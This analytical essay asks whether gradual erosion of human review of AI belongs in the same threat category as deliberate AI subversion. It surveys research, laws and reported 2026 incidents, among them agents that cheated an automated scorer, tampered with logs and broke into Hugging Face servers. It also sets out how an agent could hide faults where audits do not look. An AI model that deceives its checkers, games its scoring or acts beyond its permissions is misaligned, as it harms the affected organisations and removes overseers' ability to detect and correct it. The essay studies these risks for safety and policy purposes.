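An unnoticed error could do far more damage in research on making powerful AI safe. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that such an error is more likely to cause human extinction than scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people who run it.

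In Wentworth's argument, a company builds an AI of roughly human ability and hopes to build a superintelligence later. A superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower people unless someone first solves some hard technical problems, so the company asks its AI to solve them. The AI produces "slop", which looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers accept it because they have little experience with the problem and can't test the solution on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company then builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

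The earlier AI could lead researchers to a catastrophe without deceiving anyone, by being sycophantic and finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. Asking it to criticise its own proposal may not help, since an argument that satisfies these particular researchers is easier to find than a real solution. Proving that it isn't scheming would not help either, because an honest AI can still be wrong.

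The disagreements among safety researchers in the *TASTE* experiment suggest that such work is hard to judge. The reviewers in Kirgis and Kapoor's study did better because they had already worked on the same questions. Nobody has worked out how to control a superintelligence, so no reviewer would have that advantage.

Wentworth's other premises are harder to test, especially the claim that a superintelligence would be lethal by default. Companies might also approach superintelligence through several generations of AI, each a little stronger than the last. Wentworth replies that each generation would then have to solve the safety problems of the next, so an early error could still ruin the result.

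Buck Shlegeris is a leading proponent of AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even against a scheming model. He accepted that Wentworth had described real limitations, but did not think they justified giving control less than about 20% of total AI safety effort. He thought that preventing an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile. Wentworth considers it sensible to put the chance of successful scheming by such an AI at 2–20%, but thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their main disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how easily it can be fixed, but had not yet debated it fully.

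They disagree about which danger deserves more effort. Slop could cause a catastrophe even if scheming were the more common problem. This is the most direct way an honest error could lead to extinction, although the superintelligence would do the final damage.

### A missing barrier against misaligned models and attackers

Weak review also makes it easier for a misaligned model or a human attacker to succeed. Even a small decline in review can matter a great deal, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the reviewers, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 64%. If the chance per attempt rises to 10%, that figure rises to 99.5%.

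Most attempts would fail, and if somebody investigates the first failure, the attacker may not be able to try again. A tired user who clicks "deny" and keeps working stops one attempt but doesn't warn anyone about the next.

Dangerous behaviour and failed safeguards have already occurred together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, about seven months after it happened, while preparing material for outside reviewers.

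Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each, so for most of them people have to rely on what one AI reports about another.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behaviour when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blames the models' motivated reasoning and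 willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

These incidents show that a safeguard can fail for months without anyone noticing, though they aren't clear cases of erosion, since there is no evidence that people used to supervise such tests better. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic also overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months. The gap was serious enough to change the company's assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

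Erosion of human review could contribute to a sudden catastrophe, but only if a person or an AI also attempted something catastrophic and was able to carry it out.

### Delegating too much to change course

The last route needs no large accident and, at least at first, no attacker. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control even if no AI gains it. The process could resemble the over-reliance that Barrett and colleagues feared at a single AI company, but across a whole society.

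Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes what people want from what they can easily measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented any. Trial and error works well for goals that are quick to measure, and machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful. Organisations will therefore tend to give AI measurable stand-ins for their real goals.

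For example, a city might use AI to reduce complaints about the police. Better policing would reduce complaints, but so would hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, officials can notice this and choose a better measure. As the system becomes more complex, they can no longer tell what is wrong, so they automate that job too and give the new system its own measurable goal. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple targets obstruct attempts at reform. Many people may get richer in the meantime, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

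Christiano's story begins as erosion, because officials are looking at the wrong numbers and no AI has to resist them. But by the end, he expects AI systems to manipulate people and suppress complaints. This counts as deliberate subversion only if the systems do it to evade the people who check them. The most doubtful step is the assumption that people would keep losing the ability to improve their measures, even though they could use AI to help.

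In the second part of the essay, some AI systems come to seek influence because influence-seeking behaviour does well in training. They are useful and look harmless until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes several automated systems to fail at once. The failures spread, and people cannot recover because they depend too heavily on the machines. Erosion alone would not cause this catastrophe, which requires AI systems that seek influence. But erosion would make those systems harder to find beforehand and leave fewer people able to manage without them.

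Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if AI systems never make a coordinated attempt to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and because the systems need human work and thought.
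3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both sources of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If enough systems drift away from human interests together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

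The second step explains why the change could be hard to see coming. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its workers productive and reasonably content, but it would have less reason to listen to them if it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits.

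Human review matters most in the third step. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand more decisions to AI because it will make those decisions better and faster, and expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind. Cutting review at one company may be a small change, but if nearly all companies do it, people lose much of their practical influence over the economy.

The first two steps plausibly describe the present. The third depends on AI replacing people in almost all work, including supervising AI. The sixth seems the least certain, because people who lose their wages could still own shares in AI companies or vote to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but steadily lose relative influence. They would still consider this an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends.

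In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, AI contributes to many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. These harms reinforce one another and gradually weaken the institutions and trust that help a society recover from shocks. Eventually, a shock that the society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The more familiar "decisive" hypothesis instead involves a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

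Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's banks for a week. The country gets through it if shops can still take cash and people trust the government's instructions. If it has lost both of these safeguards, the attack could cause panic and shortages. Human reviewers of AI could have contributed to that loss by letting through many small errors that each seemed harmless.

Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, so no one can yet use the hypothesis to judge how close a society is to collapse. The hypothesis also needs an explanation of why the collapse would be permanent. Societies have rebuilt after wars and epidemics, and a weaker society may still be able to recover, but more slowly.

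### Would people notice and correct course?

People often correct visible errors, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic model and Amazon did after its outages. Christiano replies that people may not take expensive precautions until they get a clear warning, and that fixing small failures promptly could prevent the medium-sized failures that would provide one. This argument is strongest when the harm is slow or hard to trace. For example, a country may never agree on which of a thousand automated decisions weakened its democracy, whereas a power company can identify the software change that caused a blackout.

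Companies and governments also have selfish reasons to keep checking AI's work. A bank loses money when its AI approves bad loans, and a government wants its army to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition will push aside those who refuse to reduce human involvement. But mistakes can make a company uncompetitive too. In Chen and Stratton's study, firms that adopted coding agents moved people from writing code to reviewing it. Competition is most likely to eliminate review where somebody else bears the harm from mistakes.

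Another objection is that people can reverse erosion as long as nothing resists them. A company that regrets cutting its reviewers can hire new ones, or tell its agents to produce less. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman made the related point that the halfway stages of the scenario would not last long. If people have reasonably well-aligned AI, he argued, they will use it to improve alignment further and undo much of the damage. If they have lost the power to do this, he expects a nearly total loss of control to follow.

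Christiano agrees that the slow phase could be brief, and suggests that a robot takeover might follow within about a year. But he regards that phase as the last chance to prevent the outcome. His median expectation, however, is that people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Christiano also explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to take work back from AI. He imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI system would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change.

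The first obstacle could develop through erosion alone, while the second requires an AI that resists. If a hospital has used AI to plan treatment for 20 years, it may no longer have enough doctors who can do the work themselves. Turning off the AI would harm patients immediately, while leaving it on might harm them later. The hospital could still train more doctors, but that would take years and a lot of money. Erosion alone can therefore make it slow and expensive to return to human work, but it's much harder to show how it could make returning impossible.

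The harms recorded so far are limited, but that is weak evidence about rare disasters. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low, partly because the model had been used for weeks without major incidents. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead.

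### When limited capability keeps the risk low

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's safety claims offers another explanation for the lack of a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The company thought its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also thought it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, but that if it had, its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe.

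Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

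The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. The conclusion is a judgement by three experts, who did not measure how often the safeguards fail.

Their reasoning matters for erosion because a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model requires several things to go wrong:

risk = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the model is capable enough × chance that the safeguards fail

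Suppose the chance of a harmful attempt is 10%. The table shows the overall risk for different levels of capability and different safeguards.

| | Safeguards fail 10% of the time | Safeguards fail 50% of the time | Safeguards fail 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that the model is capable enough | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 50% chance that the model is capable enough | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

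In the top row, the risk stays below 0.1% even if the safeguards almost always fail. A company in this position will probably have a clean record whether or not its reviewers pay attention. If managers credit the safeguards for that record, they may decide that it is safe to cut review further. Suppose the safeguards fail 50% of the time at first and 90% of the time after the cuts. If the model also becomes much more capable in the meantime, the risk rises from 0.05% to 4.5%, a 90-fold increase. Weaker review less than doubles the risk, and the model's greater capability accounts for the rest of the increase.

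The percentages are made up, and the formula treats capability and safeguards as independent. In practice, a more capable model may be better at getting past safeguards, and its work may be harder for people to judge. But more capable models can also make better monitors. If monitoring improves quickly enough, a company could reduce human review without increasing the overall risk, though it would need evidence that the monitoring works.

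AI systems are becoming more capable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

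It is also becoming harder to tell when a model has become too capable for the risk to stay low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A company that waits for a test to show it needs stronger review may act too late, because it takes time to train reviewers who can understand the work.

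## Does erosion belong in the same threat category as deliberate subversion?

A company that assesses its AI against a list of named threats may never test its own reviewers if weak human review isn't on the list. Erosion of human review is a form of passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, often within a single team or company, while deliberate subversion is active loss of control, in which an AI undermines that oversight. Some researchers and lawmakers treat passive and active loss of control as the same kind of danger. Others study only the active kind or put the passive kind under a different heading.

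### How existing classifications differ

Bengio (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, put both erosion and deliberate subversion under "loss of control". In the passive scenarios, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. In the active scenarios, an AI might hide what it is doing or make itself hard to shut down. Most of the discussion concerned active scenarios, which researchers had studied more. Bengio also noted that the field had no standard terms for these scenarios.

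A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited their discussion of loss of control to active scenarios. In a footnote, they referred readers interested in passive ones to a section on human autonomy, which covers them only partly. That section discusses automation bias and fading skills, as well as emotional dependence on chatbots and the quality of online information. They mention there that people with weaker decision-making skills might oversee AI less well in critical sectors, but they consider this "highly speculative".

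Their definition of loss of control covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the definition itself doesn't require separating erosion from deliberate subversion. A hospital that no longer has enough doctors to work without its AI might fit it, even though no AI has resisted anybody. The footnote excludes this case because of how the hospital came to depend on the AI.

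*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out passive scenarios. It concentrates on AI systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably". This is a good reason to study power-seeking, but it compares a resisting AI with an unpredictable one, not with people who have stopped checking. A resisting AI is probably harder to recover from than most erosion too, since a company can hire new reviewers without an AI opposing it, but Uuk and colleagues don't make that argument.

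Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions of loss of control disagreed on basic points, such as whether the AI has to be more intelligent than people and whether people could ever regain control. They proposed sorting events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

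The cause of a harm doesn't affect its class in this scheme. Stix and colleagues accept both misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as triggers, so a blackout caused by an agent's honest mistake belongs in the same class as an equally bad one caused by sabotage. But they left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their scheme therefore covers the accidents that weak review lets through, but not a slow loss of human influence over many years.

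Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working control loop, in which somebody senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Human review is such a loop. It fails at the sensing stage whether a tired user doesn't notice that a command is dangerous or an agent falsifies the log that the user reads. By this definition, both are losses of control. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in this sense has existed since long before any superintelligent AI.

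The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, doesn't settle the matter either. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes loss of control as a risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Those words could cover a company that can't switch off its AI because nobody else knows how to do the work. But the possible causes listed in the next sentence are all traits or behaviours of the model, such as misalignment, deception and power-seeking. The "level of human oversight" appears in a separate list of sources of systemic risk in general. A developer who follows the Code should therefore consider weak oversight at some point, but could easily leave it out when assessing loss of control.

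California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, covers both dangers separately. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident can involve a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. It can also involve a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This second description can apply even if the AI did nothing to remove the oversight. If a person approved a devastating cyberattack without reading the request, a court might have to decide whether that approval counted as meaningful oversight. But because the damage must come from a single incident, the definition excludes harm that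 builds up through thousands of careless approvals.

### Reasons to treat them as one threat

A company that loses a database because nobody read the approval request is no better off than one that loses it to sabotage. Safety engineers often analyse accidents this way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses AI using a method from industries such as aviation. Engineers first identify the limits within which a system is safe. If it goes outside them, they conclude that control has failed and look for the reason in the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

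Harm can occur even when every part works as intended. For example, an agent may propose a cleanup command that its instructions permit. The approval prompt shows the command accurately, the user approves it within the minute that the company allows, and the command deletes the database. An investigator who looked only for a misbehaving AI would not find the cause.

Many defences also work against both dangers. Stix and colleagues recommend paying attention to where an organisation uses an AI, which resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. They chose these partly because researchers don't yet understand which abilities and tendencies would lead an AI to escape control. They add that malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved alignment. An agent that has no permission to delete a live database can't do it by mistake, on a hacker's instructions or in pursuit of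 a goal of its own. A company can therefore justify strict permissions without first working out which danger is greater.

Erosion and subversion can each make the other worse. When review is weak, a subversive agent needs less skill to get past it. An agent that hides its failures builds up a clean record, which managers may use as a reason to cut review. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in AI safety, security and open-source investigation. They concluded that oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Operators would do the same if an agent seemed useful only because it hid its mistakes. If one department handles review costs and another handles deception, the first may cut reviewers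 because of a clean record that the second has reason to doubt.

Finally, outsiders often can't tell whether a failure was deliberate. Suppose an agent falsely reports that its tests passed, and an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that it lied. Rereading the report gives the investigator no reason to change that estimate, because an honest mistake would have produced the same text.

A pattern would be more informative. Suppose people check the results of half of all tasks, and the agent has made eight false reports, all on tasks that nobody was going to check. If its errors had nothing to do with the checks, this would happen once in 256 times (0.5^8). If a deceptive agent would lie only on unchecked tasks, the chance that this agent is deceptive becomes:

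(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/256) ≈ 97%

Even this could be misleading. People may skip the checks on the hardest tasks because those checks take longest, and an honest agent also makes most of its mistakes on hard tasks. The investigator would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and see records of what the reviewers had planned to check, which few outsiders have. A regulator that collected reports only on proven subversion would therefore miss many incidents that deserve investigation.

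### What changes when someone adapts to the checks

The best argument for separating the two is that a subversive AI can respond to the defences. Suppose a company audits a random 5% of an agent's actions, and the auditors recognise every fault they see. If the agent makes the same honest mistake 100 times, the chance that the audit catches at least one instance is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Catching the mistake once may be enough, because engineers can then search for the other instances and fix the cause. On average the mistake will occur 20 times before the auditors see it, so the audit won't prevent the early damage, but it will almost certainly end the problem.

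Suppose the audit covers program code but not configuration files, which control how the program runs. An agent that knows this and wants to avoid detection can put its fault in a configuration file, where the audit will never find it, even if the auditors read every line of code and the agent repeats the fault 10,000 times. An honest mistake might also occur only in configuration files, but if the company later extends the audit to them, it will probably find the mistake. By then, a subversive agent may have moved to something else that nobody checks.

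The company can make this harder by auditing a secret, random sample of everything the agent does, so the agent can't tell which actions will escape review. But if the agent misbehaved only once, a 5% audit would miss it 95% of the time. This is unacceptable if one act can do lasting damage, for example by sending a secret key to an outside server. A small audit is good at finding repeated errors, but to stop a rare, deliberate act, the company has to block it in advance or examine every action that could cause such damage.

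Erosion also weakens audits, but the company can correct for it. If auditors check 5% of the actions and recognise only a fifth of the faults they see, each occurrence of a mistake has a 1% chance of discovery. The chance of finding a mistake repeated 100 times is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Auditing 25% of the actions would restore this to 99.4%, as long as the auditors kept up the same standard. By contrast, reading more code would not find a fault in a configuration file.

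The adversary who adapts to a company's checks can be a human rather than the AI. In a prompt injection, an attacker can study those checks and keep trying new instructions until an agent follows them, while the agent makes no attempt to evade anybody. The company should plan for an adversary in that case too. The distinction between passive and active loss of control is therefore a poor guide to whether a random audit is enough, because that depends on whether anybody, human or AI, is trying to get around the audit.

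### Differences in evidence, remedies and responsibility

Researchers can measure erosion by planting errors and counting how many get past reviewers. Subversion is much harder to study. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. They rated none of the studies highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

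The assessment argues that a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, nobody should release an AI onto the internet to find out whether people could stop it from spreading. The assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't consider the break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents attacked real systems.

Evidence from ordinary use is weak in a different way, because people are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which examined more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Since the sample probably contains too many strange conversations, dividing 698 by 183,000 wouldn't give the rate in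 ordinary use. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers has other faults, but it produced a refusal rate with a margin of error.

If a regulator demanded the same standard of proof for both dangers, it would tend to act on erosion and neglect subversion. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may seem less well supported than equally serious risks with simpler causes. Combining the evidence in one category would create the opposite problem, because a hundred good studies of inattentive reviewers could make "loss of control" look well established without showing whether any AI resists correction.

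Investigators also have to look in different places. Bollinger and colleagues describe one scenario in which an agent escapes and acquires resources for itself, and another in which a legitimately installed agent goes beyond what its institution intended. Investigators might detect the first by watching for unexpected network connections, and the second by studying purchasing records, budgets and the way staff respond to the agent. Bollinger and colleagues consider the second scenario more urgent because it requires no ability that AI systems lack today.

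Some remedies help with one danger and make the other worse. Asking an honest agent to mark the steps it is least sure about is an easy way to direct a tired reviewer's attention, but a subversive agent could use these marks to draw attention away from its sabotage. If a company publishes exactly what its reviewers check, outsiders can more easily notice when the reviewers check less, but the company also reveals what goes unchecked. It could instead publish how many items it audits and how many errors it finds, while keeping secret which items it selects.

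Other remedies each address only one of the two dangers. Shorter queues give a reviewer more time but don't help if the agent has forged the log, and protecting the log from the agent doesn't help if nobody reads it.

Responsibility also differs. When a tired employee approves a harmful command, the obvious questions are about the employer that set the workload and the company that designed the approval prompts. The developer that trained and tested an agent bears more of the responsibility if the agent deceives its reviewers. An employer that calls both cases "loss of control of AI" can make a predictable failure of its own review sound like something the AI did.

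A very broad category can also become uninformative. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where people use the term for minor events and others stop taking it seriously. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports of careless approvals a year and five reports of agents that evaded their monitors. If the number of evasions doubles, the total rises by only 0.05%, and anyone who looks only at the total will miss the change.

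A broad label doesn't guarantee that anyone pays attention to erosion, either. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening", but the examples that followed were of models in research settings that deceived evaluators or changed code to avoid a shutdown. In the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Chin and colleagues propose seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, misgeneralised goals and drift in the model's behaviour. All seven concern the model, so an organisation could monitor them without noticing that its reviewers had stopped reading the model's output.

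### An easy case and a harder one

The tired programmer who approves the deletion of a database is a clear case of erosion. If the company treated the incident as subversion, it might spend weeks searching the model for hidden motives instead of checking the number of approval prompts, the agent's permissions and the backups. In this case, keeping erosion and subversion separate leads to the right remedy sooner.

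A model that has learned to please its raters is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues discuss sycophancy under human autonomy, but in their section on loss of control, they cite as an example of misalignment an experiment in which human feedback made models more convincing without making them more correct. Training on human approval therefore falls into both of their categories.

The errors that remain after training are mostly ones that raters miss. This is erosion as long as the model does not try to evade anyone, but a random audit may still fail in much the same way as it would against an adversary. If the auditors look for the same things as the raters, they may recognise none of these errors, even if they check every output.

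The developer could give auditors trusted answers to compare with the model's. If the auditors recognise half of the faults they see, a 5% audit finds a fault that recurs 100 times with a probability of 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92%. But if the developer then trains the model on their verdicts, training will start to favour errors that the auditors also miss. To keep the audit reliable, the developer has to keep at least some of its results out of training. A developer would take a similar precaution against a subversive AI by keeping its audit plans secret, although in erosion the model isn't trying to hide anything.

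### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both subversion and a failure of human review. OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained access to the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The main driver was a highly capable model that OpenAI used only for internal research.

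*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the agents. There were about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat throughout the test. They then worked together for days to trick the automated scorer into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This was deliberate subversion, because the agents were trying to deceive a system that checked their work.

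The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its own security.

People had seen warnings well before this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team realised in late May that some models under test had used a security flaw to get online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

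The agents tried to conceal their actions, but the alert still reached the staff, so deception doesn't fully explain why the evaluation continued. As with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, somebody noticed a problem and the company carried on. The decision shows that a company can detect subversion and still fail to act on it. It doesn't prove that review had eroded, which would require evidence that staff used to stop similar tests more readily.

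Training also contributed. The Next Web reports that it sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Similar selection makes a model please its raters, but these agents went on to deceive the system that scored them.

The incident supports the argument that defences overlap. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later ran its automated review system on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The same kind of review can stop an honest agent from deleting the wrong files. Models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could also fall more than 100-fold when they worked with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses.

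However, a test on old recordings can't show how the agents would have responded to a live reviewer. They had spent days trying to fool a scorer and might have tried to fool the reviewer too. A flag also achieves nothing if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did in June.

Public discussion of the break-in shows the risk of emphasising only one side. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a dispute over a commentator's comparison of the agents' message boards to several AI "civilizations". Critics objected that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax security and monitoring. Fortune's writer accepted the point about accountability, but thought that such metaphors help people without technical training understand the incident. Describing it purely as an oversight failure would be just as incomplete,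 because that would leave out the 1,200 agents and their attempts to cheat, and better-rested staff would not have made the scorer harder to fool.

### Sorting by outcome, mechanism or remedy

The table shows how the three cases look under different ways of sorting.

| Case | Outcome | Mechanism | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired programmer | A lost database, minor if there is a backup | Erosion | Fewer prompts, tighter permissions, backups |
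| Model trained to please raters | Wrong answers that may reach many users | Erosion through training | Auditors with trusted answers, and results kept out of training |
| Hugging Face break-in | Intrusion into two companies' systems | Subversion and a failure to act on warnings | Stronger containment, protected logs, a rule for when an alert stops a test |

Sorting threats by outcome helps with planning for emergencies and deciding which dangers deserve the most money. A hospital without electricity needs generators, whatever caused the blackout. A law based on outcomes also prevents a company from avoiding its duties by arguing that its AI meant no harm. But harm can take a long time to appear. An agent may evade its monitors for months without doing any damage, and a team may stop reading what it approves without having an accident.

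SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law has no matching category for failed human review, so a developer that discovered its reviewers missed 95% of planted errors wouldn't have to report that as a critical safety incident.

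Sorting by mechanism works better for research and for investigating what went wrong. It shows researchers whether to test people or models, and it helps investigators establish who could have prevented the harm. But it requires evidence about the cause, which may be missing, and an investigator who had to choose strictly between passive and active would have to leave out half of what happened in the Hugging Face case.

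Engineers setting up an agent can sort threats by remedy. They don't know whether the next failure will be a mistake or an attack, so they can start with limits that help against both, such as narrow permissions and the ability to undo changes. They can then add secret audits and protected logs against an adversary, and planted errors and shorter queues to keep reviewers alert. But they can't learn from a list of remedies how likely each danger is, so they still need evidence about mechanisms and outcomes to decide how much to spend.

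Erosion and subversion therefore belong in the same category for judging how much harm a loss of control could do, but researchers and companies should measure and plan for them separately. An incident can count as both, and reporting systems could record this with little extra work. Under SB 53, California's form for critical safety incidents has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The state could also ask whether the AI acted to evade or deceive anything that checked it, and whether anyone saw a warning beforehand and what they did about it.
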